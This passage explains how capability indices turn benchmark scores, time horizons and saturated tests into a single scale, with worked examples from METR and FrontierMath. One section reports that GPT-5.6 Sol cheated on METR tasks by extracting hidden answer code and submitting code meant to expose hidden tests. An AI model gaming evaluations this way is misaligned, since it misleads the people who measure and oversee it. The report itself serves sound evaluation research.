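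For speed-ups, the share of running time saved gives a score between 0 and 1 without any human reference. A program that runs s times faster saves 1 − 1/s of its original time, so a 2-fold speed-up scores 50%, a 10-fold speed-up 90% and a 100-fold speed-up 99%. The log-odds of this score are ln(s − 1), which works well for large gains but exaggerates tiny ones. Going from a 0.1% to a 1% speed-up counts as much as going from 2-fold to 11-fold. In METR's test, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, which this formula would have magnified.

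### Logarithms and goalposts

Earnings can range from a few dollars to millions, so dividing them all by a large maximum would leave most models near zero. Taking logarithms first gives each tenfold increase the same weight. The analyst then chooses two goalposts, a lower value L that counts as 0 and an upper value U that counts as 1:

p = (ln x − ln L) / (ln U − ln L)

With goalposts of $100 and $100,000, a model that earns $1,000 covers one of the three tenfold steps and scores 0.33. If the analyst raises the upper goalpost to $1 million, there are four steps, and the same model with the same earnings scores 0.25.

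| Earnings | Upper goalpost $100,000 | Upper goalpost $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| $10,000 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| $50,000 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| $200,000 | 1 (after cutting from 1.10) | 0.83 |

A fitted index can compensate for part of this change by giving the benchmark a higher difficulty and a different slope, but not for all of it, because the relative sizes of the steps between scores also change. With the lower maximum, going from $10,000 to $50,000 adds 1.50 to the log-odds, slightly more than the 1.39 added by going from $1,000 to $10,000. With the higher maximum, the same two steps add 0.73 and 1.10. The upper goalpost therefore acts like the ceilings in the previous section, and its position matters most for the models closest to it.

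The lower goalpost also hides differences between models. Zero and negative earnings have no logarithm, so a model that loses money gets a score of 0, the same as one that earns $100.

The United Nations Development Programme has long dealt with these choices in its Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education for each country. It takes the logarithm of income per person and rescales it between a minimum and a maximum, which were $100 and $40,000 during the 2000s. From 2010 the maximum was the highest income any country had reached, and since 2014 it has been $75,000. An income of $10,000 scores 0.77 with a maximum of $40,000 and 0.70 with a maximum of $75,000.

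The UN gives full marks for income to countries above $75,000, partly because research suggested that income beyond that level adds little to people's wellbeing. A test of how much money an AI model can make has no such natural maximum. A maximum based on the best result so far would be out of date as soon as a better model appeared. It is easier to copy the UN's practice of recalculating earlier years with the current method and warning readers not to compare values from different editions.

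The limits that Artificial Analysis sets for the Elo rating in its office-work benchmark are also goalposts. The company doesn't need to take logarithms, because equal steps in Elo already multiply the odds of winning by the same factor.

### Win rates

An Elo rating can also become a percentage if the analyst picks one opponent and asks how often each model would beat it. In the usual version of the system, a model with rating R beats an opponent with rating R₀ at the rate

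expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R − R₀) / 400))

This is the capability equation in different units, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty and a slope of about 0.0058 per rating point, so win rates against a fixed opponent should suit the index well.

The opponent has to be about as strong as the models being compared. Against an opponent rated 1,000, models rated 1,200 and 1,300 would win 76% and 85% of the time. Against an opponent rated 400, they would win 99.0% and 99.4% of the time, and ordinary noise would hide the difference. The analyst then needs a stronger opponent, which in effect creates a new benchmark with its own difficulty.

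Averaging a model's win rate against all the other models removes the need to choose one opponent, but the average falls whenever stronger models are added to the list, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Win rates also depend on the preferences of whoever judges the contests.

### Giving the score its own equation

An index could also leave unbounded scores as they are and use a different equation for them:

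y = a + bC + error

Here y is the logarithm of a model's earnings, speed-up or time horizon, or simply its Elo rating. C is the same capability as in the S-curve for the other benchmarks. The fit estimates a and b, which serve the same purpose as a benchmark's difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues' formula for turning capability into a time horizon has this form, but they fitted it after estimating the models' capabilities.

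This method needs no goalposts, and the best models never reach a ceiling. It can also use incomplete results. If a tester knows only that a model's time horizon is above 16 hours, the fit can favour capability estimates that predict a longer one, without treating 16 hours as the exact value.

But the method assumes that the logarithm of earnings rises linearly with capability. It also lets a single benchmark strongly affect the leading models' index scores, because a tenfold increase in earnings always counts the same, even if it comes from a trick that works only in one simulated business. On an S-curve, the difference between two very high expected scores is small.

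The analyst also has to decide how much weight to give an error in log-dollars relative to an error in percentage points. Epoch AI's Bayesian fit already estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so an extended version could estimate this weight from the data. With a least-squares fit, the analyst would have to set it by hand.

### How METR measures time horizons

Epoch AI's list of benchmarks for the index includes METR Time Horizons. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the values come directly from METR, in minutes or hours. Epoch AI doesn't state in either place how it converts these values into scores between 0 and 1.

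The way a time horizon is converted to a score could matter. METR puts GPT-5's horizon at about 3 hours, which would score 0.76 on a logarithmic scale with goalposts of 1 minute and 16 hours, but 0.57 if the upper goalpost were 160 hours. Because the current index includes METR's horizons, agreement between the index and METR's results is no longer entirely independent evidence for either, although METR's data are only one of 59 benchmarks.

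METR's scale has no maximum, but the test behind it is an ordinary set of tasks that a model passes or fails. The original 170 tasks ranged from choosing the file most likely to contain a password, which takes a few seconds, to software projects that take around 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on most of them, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

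Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted an S-curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope. If h equals t, the model should succeed half the time. The equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR gets the difficulty from human times instead of estimating it from the models' scores, and it uses a separate slope for each model instead of for each benchmark.

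Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and about 15 minutes at 80%. These two values imply a slope of about 1, which gives the following predictions.

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 30 hours | 3% |

A time horizon is therefore not the longest task a model has completed, although Epoch AI's short description of the measure suggests that it is. Nor is it how long a model can work on its own, since models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A 50% success rate is an average over tasks of a given length, and a model may do much better on some of them than on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on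 another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How good a measure of difficulty is human time?

Longer tasks are usually harder for models, but difficulty doesn't rise evenly with length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 METR tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but logarithmic goalposts would score the two steps equally because both are tenfold increases.

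The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation and found that the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

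The pace of growth is more reliable, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change how quickly they double. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, replaced METR's S-curve with one that assumes only that longer tasks are never easier. The new curve predicted held-out results somewhat better, and the doubling time rose from 121 to 130 days. ErnestScribbler warns that the pace could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times recorded for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easier tasks. The public data can't reveal whether this happened.

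The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision than for its mostly software-based tasks. Its main figures are for well-defined technical work whose results a program can check.

### Why Claude Mythos Preview got "at least 16 hours"

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. It began to run out of tasks hard enough for the best models. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the error bars, but models soon improved enough to make the estimates imprecise again. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

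METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

As a rough calculation, suppose two models have horizons of 16 and 40 hours, both with a slope of 1. On tasks that take a person 20 hours, the first should succeed 44% of the time and the second 67%. On five such tasks, they would average about 2.2 and 3.3 successes, so one lucky or faulty task could hide the 2.5-fold difference in their horizons. Shorter tasks also provide some information, but only if the S-curve keeps its assumed shape beyond the lengths that METR can test well.

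An index that recorded Mythos Preview's horizon as exactly 16 hours would probably understate it. The released version's horizon might be longer still, since Epoch AI found that version much stronger than the early one in cyber tests.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol got three values

The next difficulty came from how METR scored the tasks. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate answers containing code that would reveal the hidden tests.

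METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Its usual rule gives too low a value if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the results for several of the long tasks that were most useful for estimating the horizon. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, although the longest tasks in the test take days.

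The unbounded scale makes the disagreement look larger than it would as a percentage. If cheating affected every attempt at 15 of the 228 tasks, for example, the share of tasks solved would differ by less than 7 points between the strictest and the most generous rule. The horizons differ by a factor of at least 24, because fitting those extra successes extends the curve far past the longest tasks. At five ECI points per doubling, the rough rate from 2025, a factor of 24 would be about 23 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

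However, METR judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research.

### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

METR has since changed its tests. In September 2026, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks, including a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). On 20 November, it published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities with the words "are getting harder to measure".

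The November update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. With longer tasks, METR should again see stronger models succeed at some tasks and fail at others, but only until models solve most of the new tasks too. It is also harder to measure how long people take on longer tasks, since one attempt at a 100-hour task takes a skilled person two and a half working weeks.

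METR also added more open-ended tasks that require judgement, where a program can't simply check the answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff rated the designs. The staff didn't consider any of them useful, so counting useful designs would give every model a score of zero.

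## What a saturated benchmark still tells the index

A test that the leading models have nearly mastered still shows that they are at least good enough to pass it, but it shows little about how far above that level they are. Unlike a test that every model fails, which may become useful when better models arrive, it can't become useful for ranking these models again.

GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the 43 problems private and scores models on those, so Astra solved 40 of 41. If we assume for simplicity that all the problems are equally hard, the 95% confidence interval for a model's true success rate is about 87% to 99.9% if it solves 40 problems and 35% to 67% if it solves 21.

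Capability depends on log-odds, and Astra's range is wider in log-odds, although it looks narrower. Astra's range, for 40 problems, is 5.5 wide, with two-thirds of it above the best estimate, while the range for 21 problems is 1.3 wide. If the test had a slope of 0.2 per ECI point, Astra's capability could be anywhere from 9 points below to 18 points above what its score suggests.

A perfect score puts a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit. A model with a true success rate of 93% would solve all 41 problems about one time in twenty, so 41 out of 41 is good evidence that a model is better than that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. Their scores on ExploitGym, 42.4% and 30.3%, leave more room to measure the gap.

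### How precision falls as scores rise

Epoch AI's noise model makes it possible to calculate how much precision is lost. At an expected score of μ, each extra point of capability raises the score by αμ(1 − μ), which is the steepness of the S-curve at that height. Dividing the noise, 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), by this steepness gives the error in capability:

error in capability = 2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

The noise and the steepness both shrink near the ceiling, but the steepness shrinks faster, so the error grows. The table shows this for a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 per ECI point and a σ of 0.05. Its last column assumes scores are equally noisy at every level.

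| Expected score | Gain in score per ECI point | Error with Epoch AI's noise | Error with constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 1.0 ECI points | 1.0 ECI points |
| 80% | 3.2 points | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.8 points | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.95 points | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.2 points | 5.0 | 25 |

Errors are the same at equal distances from the floor and the ceiling, so a score of 5% is as imprecise as one of 95%. A fit that combines several benchmarks weights each in inverse proportion to the square of its error. Under Epoch AI's noise model, about five scores of 95%, or 25 scores of 99%, provide as much information as a single score of 50%.

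The constant-noise column comes from a simpler model of a benchmark as a sensor with the same noise over its whole range. With values estimated from Epoch AI's public data, this model converts a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 into an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% into 176 ± 4. Under Epoch AI's assumption, the error would grow from 0.75 to only about 1.7.

The assumption of constant noise can't be right near the ceiling, because scores there have almost no room to rise. For a test of n independent questions, each answered correctly with probability μ, the standard deviation of the score is √(μ(1 − μ)/n), which shrinks as μ approaches 1. Epoch AI's formula has the same form, with n = 1/(4σ²), so a σ of 0.05 corresponds to a test of 100 questions.

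But Epoch AI's formula may underestimate the error near the ceiling, because some errors don't shrink there. If 2% of a test's answer key is wrong and nobody has noticed, the best models will all lose about two points. In the example above, the formula gives a standard deviation of only one point at an expected score of 99%. For a saturated benchmark that nobody has audited, the real error probably lies between the two columns.

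### From about 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath in July 2025 because reasoning models were making progress on the three easier tiers. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, often from several weeks of their own research. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), puts the best score at launch at about 5%. Together, the models had solved three problems, and those solutions relied on assumptions they hadn't justified. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

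Wolf (2025) reports in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the top score a few days after the launch was 6.3%, or 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI scored. The table shows later results, with those from the original version rescaled to its 60% ceiling.

| Model | Version | Problems solved | Score | Rescaled score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Original | 3 of 48 | 6% | 10% | −2.2 |
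| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 6 of 48 | 13% | 21% | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 18 of 48 | 38% | 63% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 34 of 41 | 83% | 83% | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 37 of 41 | 90% | 90% | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 40 of 41 | 98% | 98% | 3.7 |

In September 2026, Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. As 量子位 explains, "all solved" means that for each problem, at least one model has solved it in at least one run. Astra still missed one problem in its scored run. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

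The rise from about 5% to 97.6% slightly exaggerates the improvement, because faulty problems held down the early scores. In November 2025, Epoch AI also raised the limit on tokens (the units of text models read and write) tenfold because models kept reaching it, but it reran only some recent, high-scoring models. Technical failures affected some scores too. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 answers, worth six points, were marked wrong because the connection to the model failed.

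Small differences in score meant little even before the test was saturated. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, and eight different problems were solved at least once.

Near the ceiling, equal gains in problems solved no longer represent equal gains in capability. Fable 5 solved three more problems than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra solved three more than Fable 5, but the first gap is 0.6 in log-odds and the second is 1.5. If the problems were equally hard, chance alone would give these gaps standard errors of about 0.7 and 1.1, so Tier 4 scores can't firmly establish which model in either pair is more capable.

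Astra's ECI has to be estimated from other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives it a general ECI of 166 and 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, both well below the 176 that the sensor model gives for a score of 95%. The sensor model's figures probably refer to the original problems, with no correction for the faulty ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's 83% on the corrected set corresponds to about 50% on the original, and its published ECI of 162 is almost exactly what the sensor model gives for 50%. If the figures do refer to the original problems, no model could have reached 95% on them, and the 176 is useful only for showing how the error grows.

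Tier 4 could distinguish leading models for about a year. After rescaling, o4-mini scored 10.4% and Fable 5 scored 90.2%. Under Epoch AI's rule, o4-mini's score is just high enough to count as informative, and Fable 5's is slightly too high. Scores on the project's newest test are still near zero. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 unsolved problems. Astra scored 3%, and the other four scored zero.

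### When a model passes everything

If a model scores 100% on every test, a higher capability estimate always fits the scores slightly better than a lower one, so the estimate grows without limit unless something other than the scores constrains it.

In a least-squares fit, the penalty for large values determines how high a model with perfect scores is placed. Suppose a model scores 100% on four tests, each with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the values that Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande. With a penalty of 0.1C², in line with their default strength of 0.1, the model's best-fitting capability is about 1.35. With a penalty ten times weaker it is 2.4, and with one a hundred times weaker it is 3.5. On the same scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The analyst's choice of penalty strength alone could therefore place the model below GPT-4 or well above GPT-5.

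In a Bayesian fit, the prior would largely determine the estimate for a model with only perfect scores, if the noise model allowed such scores. Every capability from far above the tests' difficulty up to the prior's limit of 50 would remain about equally plausible. The average would fall roughly halfway between the tests' difficulty and that limit, and raising the limit to 100 would roughly double it.

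Epoch AI clips scores to between 0.001 and 0.999 before the fit so that a perfect score doesn't make extremely high capability estimates fit best. A perfect score becomes 99.9%, which would be an unlikely result for a model predicted to score 99.9999%.

The estimate still depends on where Epoch AI puts the limit. Suppose a test has 41 equally hard questions and a slope of 0.2 per ECI point. Chance alone gives its score a σ of 0.078. If a model answers all 41 correctly, its score is clipped to 99.9%, and its best-fitting capability is 24 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Clipping at 99% would make it 19 points, and clipping at 99.99% would make it 27. Going from 40 correct answers to 41 raises the estimate by 7.5 points, while going from 20 to 21 raises it by half a point. Clipping also can't separate two models that both score 100%, and 99.9% is a more precise figure than 41 questions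 can support.

These large jumps matter little if other tests provide better evidence of the model's capability, because the Bayesian fit gives high scores little weight. Epoch AI ensures there is some better evidence by requiring at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. Even at a score of 90%, the error is only 1.7 times that at 50%. In the earlier example, four scores of 90% on similar benchmarks would determine a model's capability to within about 0.8 points, if their errors were independent. Once a model qualifies, Epoch AI uses all its scores, including those near 0 and 1.

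The rule is most likely to exclude the strongest models. If a new model scores above 90% on everything except three very hard tests, it can't enter the index until someone runs it on another hard benchmark. The index could therefore miss a new leader when few of its tests remain unsaturated.

Under this rule, chance also decides some borderline cases. If a model's true score on a test is 92%, that test counts towards the four only when the model happens to score lower. Models that qualify this way will look slightly weaker than they are. The rule also doesn't require variety, so all four scores could come from mathematics tests.

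### Why old benchmarks stay in the fit

WinoGrande and GSM8K add almost nothing to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, but they help place the models of 2023 on the index. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. The GSM8K score is not ideal, but it is more informative, because a score of 1% is as imprecise as one of 99%. Epoch AI added older benchmarks, using scores from developers' reports, because a wider range of difficulties makes the estimates more precise.

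A reader of Epoch AI's launch post wanted it to include earlier models and benchmarks, arguing that without them there was little evidence of how the method would work once today's tests became saturated. Older data would test the method on benchmarks that are already saturated, but Ho and colleagues found that few models from before 2023 have enough results.

The main argument for removing old tests is contamination. Their questions have been public for years, and the answers may be in models' training data. Contamination hardly matters for a leading model that would score 99% anyway. But if it raises a weaker new model's score from 70% to 90%, the model's log-odds on that test rise by 1.35, or almost 7 ECI points at a slope of 0.2.

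Contamination can also distort the links between old and new tests. If the models that took both have inflated scores on the old one, the fit will underestimate the old test's difficulty. It will then place models that took only the old test too low, and progress since those models will look too fast.

Fresh questions can help check whether leaked answers inflated a score. After Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI tested it on a new version built from software flaws found in the previous three months. Questions that a developer hasn't seen can serve the same purpose. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI scored in the original Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few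 problems the difference may be due to chance.

Faulty questions are a more serious problem, because they limit the scores of the best models as long as the test is in use. If strong models lose five points to a bad answer key on an easy test, the fit has to lower their estimated capabilities, raise the benchmark's noise or make its slope shallower. A shallower slope also affects the older models. Llama 2-7B scored 17% on GSM8K and GPT-4 scored 92%, a gap of 4.0 in log-odds. Their published ECI values are 28 points apart. If GSM8K alone determined the ECI gap and hidden faults made its slope a fifth shallower, the ECI gap would grow to 35 points.

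Some old tests also measure narrow skills, so small differences between high scores on them may reflect skill at one type of question more than general capability. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do far better on abstract puzzles than on difficult science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can fit both.

All three arguments are strongest for high scores from new models. They give less reason to discard the middling scores of earlier models, for which the test was hard, so removing a whole benchmark usually does more harm than good. An analyst could instead keep the benchmark and drop only its extreme scores. Ho and colleagues did this with simulated data, keeping only scores between 5% and 95%. But dropping a score of 98% discards the useful fact that the model is at least fairly capable. Recording it as "at least 95%"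 would keep that fact, just as an index could use METR's "at least 16 hours".

### How saturation can hide or imitate a change of pace

Epoch AI called the index "saturation-proof" at its launch. This is true only if testers keep adding benchmarks that the best models haven't mastered, which is becoming harder. In May 2026, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued that new reasoning benchmarks will have to give up at least one of four features: a text-only format, short tasks, easy grading, and questions on which human experts beat the models.

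If harder tests arrive late, saturation can hide an acceleration in capability. Two new models may differ greatly in capability but both score between 97% and 100% on almost everything, so their scores give little evidence that they are far apart. Any penalty on large values in the fit pulls their estimates down further. When someone runs both on a harder test, a refit will move their estimates apart, and the acceleration will appear in the record months after it happened.

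Saturation can also make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. On Tier 4, with a slope of 0.2, the three-problem gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 would be worth about 3 ECI points, and the three-problem gap between Fable 5 and Astra about 7. If the models had appeared at equal intervals, an index based on this test alone would show the pace of progress more than doubling, although one or two lucky answers could account for most of the difference. With many benchmarks, such errors partly cancel out, unless the leading models have saturated most of the tests.

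Ho and colleagues used simulations to see how quickly their method could detect a real acceleration. In one set-up, they created 600 simulated models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks, and tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Capabilities rose steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while the benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. The researchers fitted the index to the resulting scores and drew a line with one bend through the best models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the line steepened by more than a set factor.

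The two to three months needed to detect a doubling applies when noise is moderate and all models speed up. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a doubling.

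The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration in 38% of runs on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. If a real doubling occurred in one of every ten periods an analyst examined, and the method always caught it, only about 23% of the alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using an alarm as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence.

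The researchers discarded scores above 95%, so the simulations left out the worst effects of saturation. The fit lost data as models outgrew the tests, but it was never tested on nearly perfect scores or hidden ceilings. A real acceleration would produce more of both. If models improve twice as fast and the tests get harder at the old rate, the models gain an extra 0.55 units a year on the tests, or about 13 ECI points. In a year, that would raise a model's score from 50% to 94% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, but only to 74% on one as shallow as WeirdML. Shallow benchmarks would therefore be especially valuable during an acceleration.

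On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the doubling the researchers required, so it didn't count as an acceleration. Including models from before 2023 lowered the factor to about 1.7. A result this close to the threshold could depend on small choices, such as how the fit treats the highest scores. Ho and colleagues also note that real accelerations may be gradual, and a line with a single bend would then be the wrong shape to look for.

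## Placing a new benchmark or a single task on the scale

As leading models master the older tests, an index needs new ones. Before a new benchmark's scores can count toward the index, the fit has to estimate its difficulty D and slope α from models that other benchmarks have already placed. The log-odds of the expected score are a linear function of a model's capability C, α(C − D), so two models are enough in principle. If a model at 140 scores 30% and a model at 150 scores 70%, their log-odds are −0.85 and 0.85. The slope is then 0.17 per ECI point, and the difficulty is 145, where the log-odds are zero.

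In practice, the models also have to be far apart in capability. Suppose chance moves each score by about 5 points. With models at 140 and 150, the estimated slope is 0.17 ± 0.03. With models at 144 and 146, it is 0.17 ± 0.14, so the true slope could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. The second pair still gives a good estimate of difficulty, because both models score near 50%, but the slope is too uncertain to predict how a much weaker or stronger model would score.

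AA-Robotics-Sim, which Artificial Analysis released in November 2026, has this problem. In this benchmark, language models write code that controls a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* lists scores from 29.1 to 71.0 out of 100 for nine models. The scores are all in the informative range, but the models are all recent and capable. GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI of 166, scored 46.1, and Claude Fable 5.1, with an ECI of 164, scored 29.1, so these two alone give a slope of 0.37. If the true ECI gap between them is 4 points instead of 2, the slope is 0.18. ECI intervals at that level are several points wide, so either slope could be right.

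Epoch AI requires at least four informative scores from each model, but its methodology states no such minimum for a benchmark.

### When every model scores near zero

If a model tries 50 equally hard tasks and solves none, its true success rate could be anything from zero to about 6%, because a model with a 6% rate would solve none about one time in twenty. The log-odds of 6% are −2.75, so the benchmark's difficulty is at least 2.75/α above the model's capability, but the result sets no upper limit on the difficulty.

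The table shows how quickly the estimate improves once the model starts to solve tasks, assuming the ARC-AGI puzzles' slope of 0.21 per ECI point.

| Tasks solved out of 50 | Difficulty relative to the model (95% range) |
|---|---|
| 0 | at least 13 points above |
| 1 | 10 to 36 points above |
| 5 | 6 to 16 points above |
| 25 | 3 points below to 3 points above |

With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, the bound in the first row would be 34 points instead of 13. Testing more models doesn't help if they all score zero, because zeros are compatible with any slope.

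Epoch AI's fit still produces a definite difficulty when a model scores zero, because it first raises scores of zero to 0.1%. For a 50-task test with only chance errors, the best-fitting difficulty is about 5/α above the model's capability. That distance depends on where Epoch AI clips the scores, as it does with perfect scores.

Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the results lie on the "flat part of the sigmoid", the nearly level bottom of the S-curve. Chance alone can cause an overestimate there. A model with a true success rate of 2% has a 36% chance of solving none of 50 tasks, and with a score of zero, the estimated difficulty rises until a penalty or a clipping limit stops it. If the model solves two tasks instead of the expected one, the estimate falls by only 0.7/α.

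In their data, most scores on the Cybench hacking puzzles, which Anthropic's best models have since mastered, were clustered near the bottom.

Their robustness tests don't show how large the overestimate is, because none compared a benchmark's difficulty estimated from early, low scores with its difficulty estimated after models had improved.

The most relevant test here replaced the S-curve with a straight line. The two fitted about equally well overall, although AIC and BIC, two standard measures for comparing statistical models, slightly favoured the S-curve. But the S-curve and the line give very different difficulties when scores are near zero. If both are equally steep at 50%, a score of 2% puts the 50% point 3.9/α above the model's capability on the S-curve, but only 1.9/α above it on the line. With a slope of α = 0.21, these gaps are about 19 and 9 points.

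### Getting a better estimate

Running older and weaker models on the new test is a good way to measure its slope, but only if the leading models score well above zero, since otherwise the weaker models will just score zero.

Partial credit can turn some of those zeros into usable scores. In the robot benchmark, no model put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials the models put only five dishes in the rack. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts but scored 71.0, because unfinished tasks could also earn points. By contrast, on the legal test Harvey LAB-AA, a single material error, such as an invented citation, reduces a submission's score on the main measure to zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A nearly complete submission could therefore score zero.

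Very easy tasks don't separate the models either. All nine models earned full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse. If the ten tasks count equally, this task adds 10 points to every model's score, which acts as a floor and should be subtracted before the fit.

A prior on the slope also helps, but it leaves considerable uncertainty. Epoch AI's Bayesian fit uses a prior in which the logarithms of the slopes have a standard deviation of around 0.5, so about 90% of slopes lie between 0.44 and 2.3 times the typical one. If the typical slope were 0.15 per ECI point, a model's failure on all 50 tasks could imply a minimum difficulty anywhere from 8 to 42 points above the model's capability, depending on the slope.

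An index could therefore publish a lower bound on the benchmark's difficulty instead of an estimate. If the model with no successes has an ECI of 166, the difficulty is above 179 assuming ARC-AGI's slope and above 200 assuming WeirdML's. Publishing both figures would show readers how much the bound depends on the slope.

The last option is to wait. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best models would gain 13 points in about eleven months and 34 points in about two and a half years. But a test on which scores start at zero may become informative much sooner if its difficulty is close to the bound or its slope is steep.

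### Which models get tested

Testers often start with the strongest models. Epoch AI said at the index's launch that it tends to evaluate frontier models first and has patchier coverage of smaller ones. This makes slopes harder to estimate and can bias the estimate of difficulty. The models at the top of an index are partly there through luck, so their true capabilities are on average slightly below their estimates. If a tester runs only these models on a new benchmark, they will do a little worse than their ECI values predict, and the fit will overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. This bias should shrink once the tester has run other models.

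Selective publication has the opposite effect. If a company reports a new benchmark only when its model does well, the benchmark looks too easy and the model too capable. Companies also choose their own evaluation settings. Anthropic reported a score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science test GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings. After the scores are rescaled to correct for guessing, the gap is 0.54 in log-odds, or 2.7 ECI points if the benchmark's slope is 0.2.

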